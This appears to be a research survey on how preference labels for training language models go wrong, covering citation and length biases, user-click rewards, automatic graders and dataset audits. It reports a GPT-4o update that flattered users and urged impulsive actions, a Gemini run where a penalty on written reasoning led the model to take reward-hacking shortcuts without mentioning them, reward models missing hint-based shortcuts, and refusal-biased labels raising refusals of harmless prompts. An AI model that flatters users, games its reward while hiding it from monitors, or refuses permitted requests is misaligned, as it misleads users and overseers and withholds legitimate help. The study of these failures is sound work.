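In Search Arena, an answer with a one-unit advantage in supporting citations has a 57% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer, and the same advantage in irrelevant citations also gives 57%. In SciArena, the chance is 54% for supporting citations and 46% for irrelevant or contradicting ones. Training on Search Arena labels would thus reward a model for adding citations whether or not they support its claims, while training on SciArena labels would modestly reward it for citing correctly.

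Expertise may explain the difference, since SciArena's initial voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training. But the platforms also differ in other ways. Both answers in a SciArena comparison draw on the same 30 retrieved passages, whereas Search Arena's systems ran their own searches. More citations there could reflect a more thorough search, which users may have had good reason to prefer. SciArena also removed bold text and bullet points, which left voters fewer surface features to judge by. In Search Arena, "irrelevant" includes some mild faults, such as a source on a related topic or a claim that goes slightly beyond its source, and SciArena's negative figure combines such faults with outright contradictions. Neither study showed the same answers to both kinds of voter, so how much of the difference comes from expertise is unknown.

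Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They adjusted for each answer's length, its amount of unique content and the model that wrote it, and they separated the number of citations from the variety of sources. An increase of one standard deviation in source variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in citation count lowered it by 3.5 points. The original analysis had found a slightly positive effect of citation count. The sign probably changed because answers with more citations usually cite more sources. Once variety is held constant, extra citations mostly repeat sources that the answer has already cited.

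On a second dataset, ResearchQA, annotators with PhD-level expertise again preferred more varied sources (11.7 points) and fewer citations (−6.5). They also penalized citations that did not match the reference list (−10.1). Their preference for longer answers was stronger, at 21.4 points, although length had no reliable effect in the SciArena votes. This result comes from only 169 comparisons between the same two models, so it may reflect those models more than experts in general, but it is still a reason not to assume that experts ignore length.

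Developers often use language models as judges because experts are expensive. Hou and colleagues tested four such judges, which saw the answers but could not open the sources. Shuffling the words in the reference titles or changing the publication years lowered the judges' preference for the altered answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses between references, so that the titles no longer led to the right pages, lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. The judges responded to references that looked wrong, but could not check whether the source supported the claim. The same is true of a reward model whose input leaves out the cited pages.

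### Choosing instruction data by length

Length can serve as a proxy even without preference pairs. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (*Long Is More for Alignment*, 2024) instruction-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses in Alpaca, a set of 52,000. They compared it with the same model tuned on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples carefully selected or written by hand. With GPT-4 as judge, the model tuned on the longest examples won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%.

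The judge may have had the same bias as the selection rule, since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Newer judges still have this problem. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), correcting for length lowered one model's score on a set of hard prompts from 20.4 to 17.3, though the answers and GPT-4.1's verdicts stayed the same.

Zhao and colleagues checked for this in several ways. A second judge, PaLM 2, also preferred their model, though it could have the same bias. The LIMA model wrote answers of similar length, so brevity does not explain its loss. Models tuned on the full Alpaca set, or on examples that GPT-3.5 had rated highly, wrote shorter answers. The researchers used prompts to bring the lengths close together, to 197 tokens against 184 in one comparison, and the model tuned on the longest examples still won. People asked to ignore length also preferred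 it to the model tuned on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 judgments.

Together these checks make it unlikely that length alone explains the gain over the full Alpaca set. The comparison with LIMA is less clear. The human study did not include the LIMA model, and people who try to ignore length may still see a longer answer as more factual, as the participants in Chen and colleagues' data did. The order reversed on benchmarks with fixed correct answers, where LIMA raised the average score from 53.1 to 55.9 and the longest Alpaca examples raised it by only about one point. Length cannot be what makes examples good in general, because LIMA's examples were more than twice as long as the ones Zhao and colleagues selected. The longest Alpaca responses were plausibly a good choice because most of the others were very short.

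### Telling useful length from padding

The main objection to treating length as a mere proxy is that longer and better structured answers often are better, and several of the results above support this. In Singhal and colleagues' study, picking the longest of eight answers helped with technical questions, where a full explanation takes space, but not with general ones. In Search Arena, the length coefficient for simple factual questions was 0.156, less than half its overall value. Zhao and colleagues analysed failures in SciArena and found that a lack of detail was one common fault. A label that favours the longer answer may therefore be correct, and a correlation between length and preference does not show that the labels are wrong.

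The test is whether the preference for a longer answer would remain if the extra words were useless. Suppose the clinic starts with the correct answer, "Keep the dressing on for two days", and writes three longer versions. One adds 40 words from the leaflet about warning signs, and another adds 40 words that repeat the advice. The third gives the wrong number of days and explains it at length.

| Comparison | A judge of content prefers | A judge of length prefers |
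|---|---|---|
| Short answer or warning signs added | Warning signs | Warning signs |
| Short answer or repetition added | Short answer | Repetition |
| Warning signs added or repetition added | Warning signs | Neither |
| Short answer or long wrong answer | Short answer | Long wrong answer |

Only the last three comparisons can distinguish the two judges, and ordinary preference data contain many pairs like the first. The second is a counterfactual pair that differs only in padding, the third pair differs in usefulness but not in length, and the fourth belongs to the conflict set.

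*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) uses the fourth design to test judges on questions with images. It includes both short correct answers paired with long incorrect ones and long correct answers paired with short incorrect ones, so that a judge can't get a perfect score by always preferring the shorter answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) gives a simple measure for such data: a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is correct, minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is.

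The same paper shows how much judges' accuracy can depend on the mix of pairs, using informativeness instead of length. When the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The judges had apparently been relying on informativeness, which usually led them to the right answer in the original test.

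An easier option is to compare only answers of about the same length. *reWordBench* (2025) checked a modified reward model this way, using only pairs of answers that differed by at most three tokens. The modified version still won 52–58% of comparisons, so longer answers could not account for its advantage. But matching length can also hide real improvements. If a model has learned to include warning signs, its answers will be longer, and matching will discard many of the pairs in which it improved. Singhal and colleagues' figures have the same limitation. Only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, which shows that nearly all of the gain came with longer answers, but not how many of the added words were padding.

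## Labels set by user clicks, automatic graders and final answers

Once the clinic's assistant answers real patients, the builder no longer has to construct pairs by hand. Patients can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, another model can grade it, and a program can check it if the question has a known answer. Developers have a good reason to collect each of these signals, but they can then train on it as a label for something it does not measure.

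### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

A click records whether a patient liked an answer, usually before the patient could know whether it was right. Suppose a patient has been taking the dressing off after one day and asks whether that is fine. "Yes, that's fine" will probably get more thumbs-up than "No, our leaflet advises two days". The intended criterion is whether the leaflet supports the answer, and the proxy is whether the patient approves of it. The two lead to different labels whenever a patient hopes to hear something the leaflet contradicts.

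OpenAI had this problem with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

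A small calculation shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose clicks make up a share $w$ of the total reward and the primary signal makes up the rest. The answer that agrees with the patient trails the correct one by 1 point on the primary signal and leads by 2 on clicks. Its overall lead is then

$$-(1-w) + 2w = 3w - 1.$$

When clicks make up 20% of the reward, the agreeing answer scores 0.4 lower than the alternative. At 40%, it scores 0.2 higher, although neither signal has changed. Tuning can amplify even a small lead.

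OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The clicks probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much, because OpenAI's account does not include a training run without the click signal.

The tests before release did not reveal the problem, for two reasons. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests use clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this one relied partly on the same kind of signal as the new reward, and a model that had learned to please users would be expected to pass.

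Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the results from users were positive. It finished the rollout on 25 April, and two days of monitoring usage and feedback made the problem clear. OpenAI then changed the model's system prompt as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

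### A reward for sounding nerdy

Developers can design an automatic reward for a specific trait, which they can't do with user feedback, but the reward may still favour something incidental. OpenAI used a reward signal to encourage the style of ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality, which was meant to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the signal also came to favour metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

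After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look alarming at the time, but the words became even more common with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which made these mentions nearly 80 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

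To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The comparison did not hold the rest of the answer constant, so the higher-scoring outputs may also have been more playful in other ways. Training on this reward would make the words more common in either case, but a counterfactual pair that replaced only the creature word would show whether the reward favoured the word itself.

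The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for that personality, yet during training creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. Some rewarded answers contained creature words, so the model produced more of them. Developers then used model-written answers as instruction-tuning examples, which could spread the habit further. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's instruction-tuning data. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. The reused examples may not be the only reason, because GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

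OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also added an instruction to suppress these words for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool. Choosing which words to filter took some judgment, because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### A preference passed on through number lists

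*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a biased judge could pass on a preference through text unrelated to that preference. The student and the judge were both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student wrote five continuations for each prompt, such as a request to extend the list "796, 689, 494". It had no special instructions, and its answers contained only numbers.

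The judge did not read the lists and give an opinion. Instead, the researchers calculated how probable each list was under two system texts, one saying that the model loves a particular animal, such as cats, and one neutral. Each list $y$ received the score

$$\Delta s(y) = \log p(y \mid x, \text{loves cats}) - \log p(y \mid x, \text{neutral}).$$

The highest-scoring list became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring list became the rejected one. The score is the same kind of log-ratio as for pairs written by two different models, so the labels favour whatever is more typical of a cat-loving version of the judge, even in a list of numbers.

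Magistrali and colleagues trained the student with DPO on up to 30,000 pairs, then trained another copy with the labels swapped. They trained a control model on pairs they had selected using the neutral text alone. They then asked each model for its favourite animal in 50 differently worded multiple-choice questions. The table shows the average change in preference for the target animal relative to the control, and the percentage of questions on which the trained model gave that animal a higher probability than the control did.

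| Target animal | Change, original labels | Change, swapped labels | Higher than control, original labels (%) | Higher than control, swapped labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 80 | 2 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 96 | 4 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 44 | 28 |

Swapping the labels is the most useful check because both versions trained on the same lists. For cats and lions, reversing the labels reversed the effect, so training on numbers alone cannot explain it. For pandas there was little effect. The version with the original labels gave pandas a higher probability than the swapped version did on only 52% of questions.

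The traits strengthened over repeated rounds of training, as the abstract reports, but only with supervised training on the chosen lists, where the effects were small to begin with. With DPO, the gap between the original and swapped versions shrank in the second round for all three animals, for example from 13.34 to 8.24 for cats.

The set-up also favours transmission. The student and judge were copies of the same model, and the researchers used the judge's internal probabilities, whereas most developers ask a judge for a written verdict. When Magistrali and colleagues asked for a verdict between two lists, the results were much less clear. With the ordinary judge told to love the animal, the student trained on the original labels gave the animal a higher probability than the student trained on swapped labels did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. The 0% for cats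 is a consistent difference in the wrong direction, which a simple failure to transmit the preference would not explain. With a judge trained to favour the animal, the figures were 2%, 84% and 62%.

The experiment therefore shows that preference labels can carry a trait that nobody could find by reading the responses, as the sycophancy in the Olmo 3 data also suggests. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary judges introduce such traits by accident. The responses also did not differ in quality, so no real criterion competed with the proxy.

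### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to look for problems. This becomes less reliable if training also affects what the model writes there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The intended property was solving the task without exploiting flaws in the grading, but the proxy was reasoning that did not mention such exploits, which a model can satisfy by using an exploit and leaving it out of its reasoning.

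Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61% is the drop in how often the reasoning contained terms related to reward hacking. Over the same period, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.

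If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts became roughly four times as common ($1.26 \times 36.4 / 11.2 \approx 4.1$), while mentioned ones became only about 10% less common. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model writing less about shortcuts, and very little from it mentioning fewer of them.

Google found the gap by examining the solutions as well as the reasoning. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports the idea that the penalty suppressed them. This is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, which might have happened anyway if shortcuts earned a high reward. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact sizes may not carry over to other training. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does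 not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Developers can avoid grading the reasoning by checking only the final answer. The label then correctly marks whether the answer is right, but the response may have reached a right answer by luck, through errors that cancel out, or from a hint.

In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used labels of this kind to train an 8-billion-parameter model that checks the work of AI agents operating a phone. The model sees the screen before and after an action. It writes down what the action required and what it should have changed, explains whether the action worked and helped with the task, and ends with "Yes" or "No". For each of 880 recorded actions, they sampled five responses. Responses whose verdict matched a human-checked label could become chosen responses, and those with the opposite verdict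 could become rejected ones. They then used DPO on the resulting 559 pairs to train the model on whole responses, including the explanations, which nobody had checked.

When only two verdicts are possible, many correct ones can be lucky guesses. Suppose 60% of responses contain sound reasoning and the right verdict, while the other 40% are guesses that are right half the time. Then 80% of responses have the right verdict, and a quarter of those have an unsound explanation.

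After a "No", the phone agent receives parts of the explanation as advice for its next step, so a wrong explanation could mislead it even when the verdict is correct. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, but they did not score the explanations separately. The finished model gave the right verdict on 82.2% of 1,082 test actions, and adding it to one phone agent raised the share of completed tasks from 29.1% to 46.2%. The feedback also included an instruction not to repeat the failed action, which could account for some of the gain even if many explanations were poor.

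A lucky guess is less likely when the answer is a number, but flawed reasoning is still common. *FAPO* (2025) found it behind 20–40% of the correct answers from several language models. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined such cases from a model trained only on outcomes and sorted them into six types. In one type, the "miracle step", the solution reaches a crucial result that nothing before it supports. Developers can build preference pairs that target these flaws. *CoME* (2026), which trains phone agents, rejects an attempt that reached the correct action through invalid steps, even when every other sampled attempt is also correct.

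### Whether reward models notice shortcuts

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tested whether a reward model that reads the whole response catches what an answer check misses. They used small models that had learned to use hidden hints. In the mathematics task, the question's index number was the correct answer. In the coding task, the solution appeared at the start of the prompt without any explanation. If a model answered correctly with the hint but not without it, Zhang and colleagues counted the response as a shortcut, even if the written reasoning looked sensible.

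The researchers built a balanced set of correct and incorrect responses, with and without shortcuts, and scored them with two top-ranked reward models from RewardBench 2. Each reward model accepted responses that scored above a threshold chosen to make the accepted answers as accurate as possible. Among accepted responses, the share with correct answers was higher than the share without shortcuts by 9.4 percentage points in mathematics and 7.15 points in code.

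This gap needs careful reading. Correct responses without shortcuts count towards both shares and cancel out, which leaves

$$\text{gap} = \text{share of correct shortcuts} - \text{share of incorrect answers without shortcuts}.$$

The gap depends on how well a reward model recognizes correct answers as well as on how it treats shortcuts. A judge that recognized correct answers perfectly and ignored how the model reached them would accept equal numbers of correct responses with and without shortcuts, giving a gap of 50 points, while one that accepted responses at random would have a gap of about zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reward models score shortcuts higher because the reasoning reads more fluently, but to show this they would need to directly compare correct responses with and without shortcuts.

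Another of their results is better evidence that the reward models had missed some shortcuts. A separate detector flagged likely shortcuts, and the researchers attached a warning to those responses before scoring. According to the paper, the share of accepted responses without shortcuts then rose by 8.28%, while accuracy held up.

The reward models may have lacked the information they needed, because the response text may not reveal whether a model would have found the answer without the hint. GPT-4o also did poorly when it read the reasoning to look for shortcuts. On code with hidden hints, its F1 scores for three models were between 0.22 and 0.38. The detector scored between 0.71 and 0.75 by measuring how early in its reasoning a model committed to an answer, which requires access to the model's internal probabilities.

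### The case for checkable answers

Despite these problems, checkable answers are probably still the most reliable source of labels for many tasks, including much of mathematics and programming. A correct check does not depend on how long a solution is, who wrote it or whether it flatters the reader. The resulting labels also favour worse reasoning only in special cases, such as when a lucky guess is chosen over a careful solution with a slip in the last line. Suppose 30% of a model's correct answers rest on flawed reasoning, the middle of the range in *FAPO*, and each pair sets a correct answer against an incorrect one. The chosen response then always has the right answer and has sound reasoning in 70% of pairs, while the rejected response always contains a mistake.

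Flawed reasoning may also become less of a problem as training continues. In *FAPO*, correct answers with flawed reasoning were most common early on, when they helped the model improve quickly. They became much rarer later but did not disappear, and rewarding them as highly as sound solutions could hold back further progress.

*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tested how much the correctness label contributes. It used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of mathematics solutions from a smaller model, covering all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers as the preferred and rejected solutions. Preferring correct answers over incorrect ones worked best, but all four combinations scored between 71.9% and 73.0%, compared with about 71.1% before training. Even preferring incorrect answers over correct ones helped a little, so some of the gain did not come from the correctness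 label. The paper attributes much of the gain to the quality of the reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the result for the reversed pairs unless many of the incorrect answers came with better reasoning than the correct ones. The differences are also small and come from one model.

The argument for checkable answers is weaker when people need more than the final answer. Many of the clinic's questions, such as whether some redness around a wound is worrying, have no single answer that a program could check, so the builder would again need human judgment, a model's judgment or written safety rules. Even the dressing question is only partly checkable. A program could confirm that an answer gives two days for a wound without stitches, but it would also accept "two days, because all small wounds heal at the same rate". A patient with stitches who read that explanation would take the dressing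 off five days too early.

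## Auditing a preference dataset before training

Suppose the clinic's builder has 10,000 pairs, made in several of these ways, and wants to know before training how well the labels match what the clinic cares about. An audit has five steps. The builder finds out how each label was assigned, lists the text features that this procedure could have introduced, and tries to predict the labels from those features alone. People then relabel a random sample using the intended criterion. Finally, the builder collects a conflict set. Predicting labels from surface features takes little work and can reveal possible proxies, but only relabelling can measure how many labels are wrong.

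### Recovering how each label was assigned

A preference file often contains only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. The builder also needs to know which model wrote each response, what prompt and sampling settings it used, who or what picked the winner, and which pairs were filtered out. For borrowed data, this means going back to the original source. HaluBench, a test of whether models can spot invented claims, took 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from an older dataset, HaluEval QA. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that the wrong answers in HaluEval QA averaged 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3, a flaw that the copied examples share.

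Once the builder knows the procedure, it suggests what to look for.

| How the label came about | Features to test |
|---|---|
| The model had the leaflet only when it wrote the chosen answer | Leaflet headings, exact figures, "our leaflet advises" |
| A larger model wrote the chosen answer | Length, bold summaries, section headings |
| The model picked the most probable words for the chosen answer and sampled the rejected one at random | Rare words, variety of vocabulary |
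| Patients clicked thumbs-up | Agreement with the patient, praise |

The source's name belongs on the list too, since generator names alone predicted human labels on videos better than a leading reward model did.

### A reproducible label can still be wrong

Symbolic Preference Labeling, a method from Lyu and Rahmani's *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), makes the first step easy. A language model records the prompt's topic and nine yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the prompt asks for an ordered procedure and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn these attributes into one of five verdicts, listed here from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict becomes the chosen one. If the verdicts tie or no rule applies, the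 pair gets no label.

The method labelled 465 of 481 pairs. Lyu and Rahmani could recompute every label and exclusion from the stored attributes without calling the language model again. They also used a logic solver to confirm that the rules never produce conflicting results for the same attributes.

These checks show that the rules were followed, but not that the attributes were right. To test some of the attributes, six people annotated 200 prompts. The published scores imply that the language model marked 73 of the comparable prompts as asking for ordered steps, and that the human majority agreed on only 30 of them. In every disagreement on this attribute, the model had marked the prompt and the human majority had not.

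One such mistake can reverse a label. Suppose a nursing student asks, for an essay, why an overdose of a common painkiller damages the liver. The language model classifies the question as related to self-harm, asked for study, and not seeking a specific method. One candidate response explains the biology and the other refuses, and which one is labeled as better depends on a single attribute.

| "Asks for ordered steps" | Verdict on the explanation | Verdict on the refusal | Chosen response |
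|---|---|---|---|
| No (correct) | Helpful compliance | Unjustified refusal | The explanation |
| Yes (wrong) | Harmful compliance | Justified refusal | The refusal |

Both labels are fully reproducible. Lyu and Rahmani did not measure how often this kind of error changes a label. The error has no effect when the prompt also asks for a specific method, because the rules treat the two attributes alike. They did not validate the response attributes at all. The rules are also coarse, since they count any informative answer to a sensitive how-to question as harmful, even if it only offers a safe alternative.

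The records can still expose a proxy before anyone trains a model. In 375 of the 465 pairs, only the rejected response is a refusal, and in the other 90, only the chosen response is. A reward model that always scored refusals lower would match 81% of the labels without using any information about whether the request was dangerous.

Lyu and Rahmani trained a 12-billion-parameter model on the pairs with DPO, in five separate runs. On average it refused 40.82% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 84.98% of 655 toxic prompts. These rates don't show whether the labels were good, but the choice of labels did affect the model's behavior. When the researchers asked the same language model for a direct verdict on each response, the labels reversed in 93 of 443 pairs. Training on those labels raised refusals of harmless prompts from 40.47% to 45.58%, with no detectable change on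 toxic prompts. Nobody has established which label was right in the 93 disputed pairs. A reviewer could at least look up the attribute and rule behind each rule-assigned label, which isn't possible with a direct verdict.

### Predicting labels from part of the input

A partial-input test predicts labels from input that leaves out information needed to apply the intended criterion. The method became well known through research on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels.

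Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) reported in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that a simple text classifier got 67% of SNLI right from the hypotheses alone, even though doing the task well should require the premise. Always guessing the most common label would have given 34%. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, the classifier scored about 53%, against a baseline of 35%. The classifier could do this because the workers' word choices often differed by label. To write a contradiction, they often added a word like "nobody" or "no", and to write something the premise implied, they replaced "dog" with "animal". Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose worked example used both "animals" and "outdoors".

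Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets, and their model beat the most-common-label baseline on six. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. On one dataset that researchers had converted automatically from older annotations, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result from models that were also given the premise. The largest relative gains came where workers had written sentences to fit a given label. On three of the five datasets where people had only judged existing sentences, the model did no better than the baseline. This would be expected if writing sentences to fit a label leaves more traces than judging existing ones, although Poliak and colleagues found no consistent trend across the construction methods.

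For preference pairs, the builder can measure each listed feature in both answers and fit a logistic regression on the differences to predict which answer was chosen. This amounts to a Bradley-Terry reward model whose score is a weighted sum of surface features. Its accuracy on held-out pairs shows how well a reward model could do with those features alone, compared with 50% for guessing. Pairs that share a question should all go in either the training set or the test set, or the classifier may score well by recognizing answers it has already seen.

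The information the test should withhold depends on the criterion. If the clinic wants answers supported by the leaflet, the test must leave out the leaflet. For a model that describes images, it must leave out the image. The earlier result that training without images worked about as well is a reason to run this test. If the criterion is politeness, the answer alone contains most of what a judge needs, so a high score without the other information would not be suspicious.

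### What the tests find in current data

The next three datasets were built to evaluate models, but their pairs have the same form as training pairs and the same tests apply.

For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had one model write two answers to each question. The prompt for the chosen answer listed what the user wanted, and the prompt for the rejected answer told the model to avoid those things. Human annotators then rated all 2,830 pairs, and problematic answers went through up to two rounds of revision. The final ratings favoured the chosen answer on the user's criteria in 2,827 pairs and tied in the other three, so the labels are about as accurate as one could hope.

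Even so, the answers differ in style. One classifier used only the frequencies of 150 common words such as "the" and "of", and another used measures such as sentence length and punctuation. Across three subject areas, they distinguished chosen from rejected answers with 61.4% to 65.0% accuracy. Accuracy would be close to 50% if these features didn't help predict which answer was chosen, so Ma and colleagues go too far in presenting the results as ruling out stylistic shortcuts. Both classifiers also scored higher in all three areas than the researchers' own 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model, although the classifiers had the advantage of training on the same kind of data as the test.

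Ma and colleagues got better evidence by rewriting every answer in different words. This changed the accuracy of six existing reward models by at most 2.1 percentage points, so those models probably did not depend much on the original wording. A model trained on such pairs might still learn to use the stylistic difference. The chosen answers also averaged 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.30 to 4.55 for the rejected ones, so the pairs differ in more than personal fit.

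A builder can only test features that somebody has thought of, so *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for them. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as short code that returns true or false for any text. The method repairs faulty code, merges near-duplicates and tests whether each pattern is associated with a label, correcting for the large number of tests. It keeps a pattern only if the association also holds in a second part of the data.

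Ravuru and Srivastava applied this search to RewardBench 2. The table shows one result for each of five parts of the benchmark. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. Precision is the share of responses with the pattern that also have the label.

| Part of the test | Pattern | Predicts | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
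| Focus | Response has over 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% |
| Safety | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 | 100% |
| Mathematics | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 2.83 | 47% |
| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates | – | – | – |

Headings roughly doubled a response's chance of being chosen, even though a precision of 47% looks like chance. Together with the odds ratio, that precision implies that only about 24% of the responses without headings were chosen.

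The strongest association is probably the least worrying, because refusing to reveal someone's personal information is presumably what the safety labels should reward. The phrase from the mathematics section has no bearing on whether a solution is correct, and may just be a habit of whatever model wrote those solutions. A person has to make this distinction, because the statistics are the same in both cases. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward models on these patterns, so the list shows only what a model could exploit. They also acknowledge that the search misses anything too subtle to express as a simple rule.

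### Pruning a dataset until the test fails

Namjoo and colleagues tested TruthfulQA, whose current version pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for each of 790 questions about common misconceptions. They measured six features of each answer: the number of negations, whether it opens with one, the rate of hedging words, word count, average word length and variety of vocabulary. A logistic regression using only these features, without the questions, classified 68.9% of the answers correctly. Most of this accuracy came from negation. For instance, the word "nothing" appeared in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones.

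Their method, Audit-Prune, removes the pairs that contribute most to this pattern. Let $\beta_f$ be the classifier's weight on feature $f$, and let $\Delta z_{i,f}$ be the difference in that feature between the correct and incorrect answers of pair $i$, measured in standard deviations. Let $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ be the same difference averaged over the dataset. Each pair gets the score

$$b_i = \sum_f |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\,\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\},$$

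so a feature counts only if the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole. The method deletes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats until the classifier does barely better than chance. It then puts back any deleted pairs that it can restore without crossing that threshold.

This left 476 pairs, on which the classifier scored 52.2%. It still scored about 69% on random subsets of the same size. Refitting matters because a version that ranked all the pairs once and deleted them in that order never brought accuracy close to chance.

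Pruning removes good data when the feature is partly legitimate. The correct answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing will happen, so many of the deleted pairs were sound. Only 6 of 22 pairs about superstitions survived, 3 of 16 about nutrition and 1 of 10 about politics. Gururangan and colleagues had warned that deleting easy examples can also create the opposite bias. If one removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that the sentence is not a contradiction. They suggested balancing such features across the labels instead. Audit-Prune's refitting guards against this reversal for its six features, but not for others.

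### A failed test does not prove the data clean

The pruned TruthfulQA passes a test based on six features. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that other features may still predict its labels. Some patterns also appear only when parts of the input are considered together.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrated this with an artificial version of SNLI that had one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Each code word appeared equally often with all three labels, but the two together always identified the label. A model given only one of the sentences learns nothing from the code, while a model given both can label every example correctly from the code words alone.

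They found a milder case in the real data. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so the classifier solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to require the full premise. One of these paired the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" with the word "camera". A person can't tell from that word whether the boy is crying, but in the training data people near a camera were usually smiling, so a hypothesis about a crying child tended to be a contradiction.

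The same thing can happen at the clinic when a feature predicts preference on one topic and rejection on another, as headings did in an earlier example. If the longer answer is chosen in 90% of the wound pairs but only 10% of an equal number of appointment pairs, length alone predicts half the labels, while length and topic together predict 90%. The builder should therefore test each feature in combination with the topic as well. Even this test would probably miss traces as faint as those in the lists of numbers that passed on a love of cats.

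### A successful test does not prove that a model uses the cue

Gururangan and colleagues also split SNLI's test examples by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled them correctly. Three strong models that read both sentences scored 92–93% on the examples the classifier got right and 69–73% on those it got wrong. The team concluded that the models relied heavily on the artifacts. But the examples the classifier got wrong may also be harder for other reasons, and the models were still about twice as accurate on them as random guessing.

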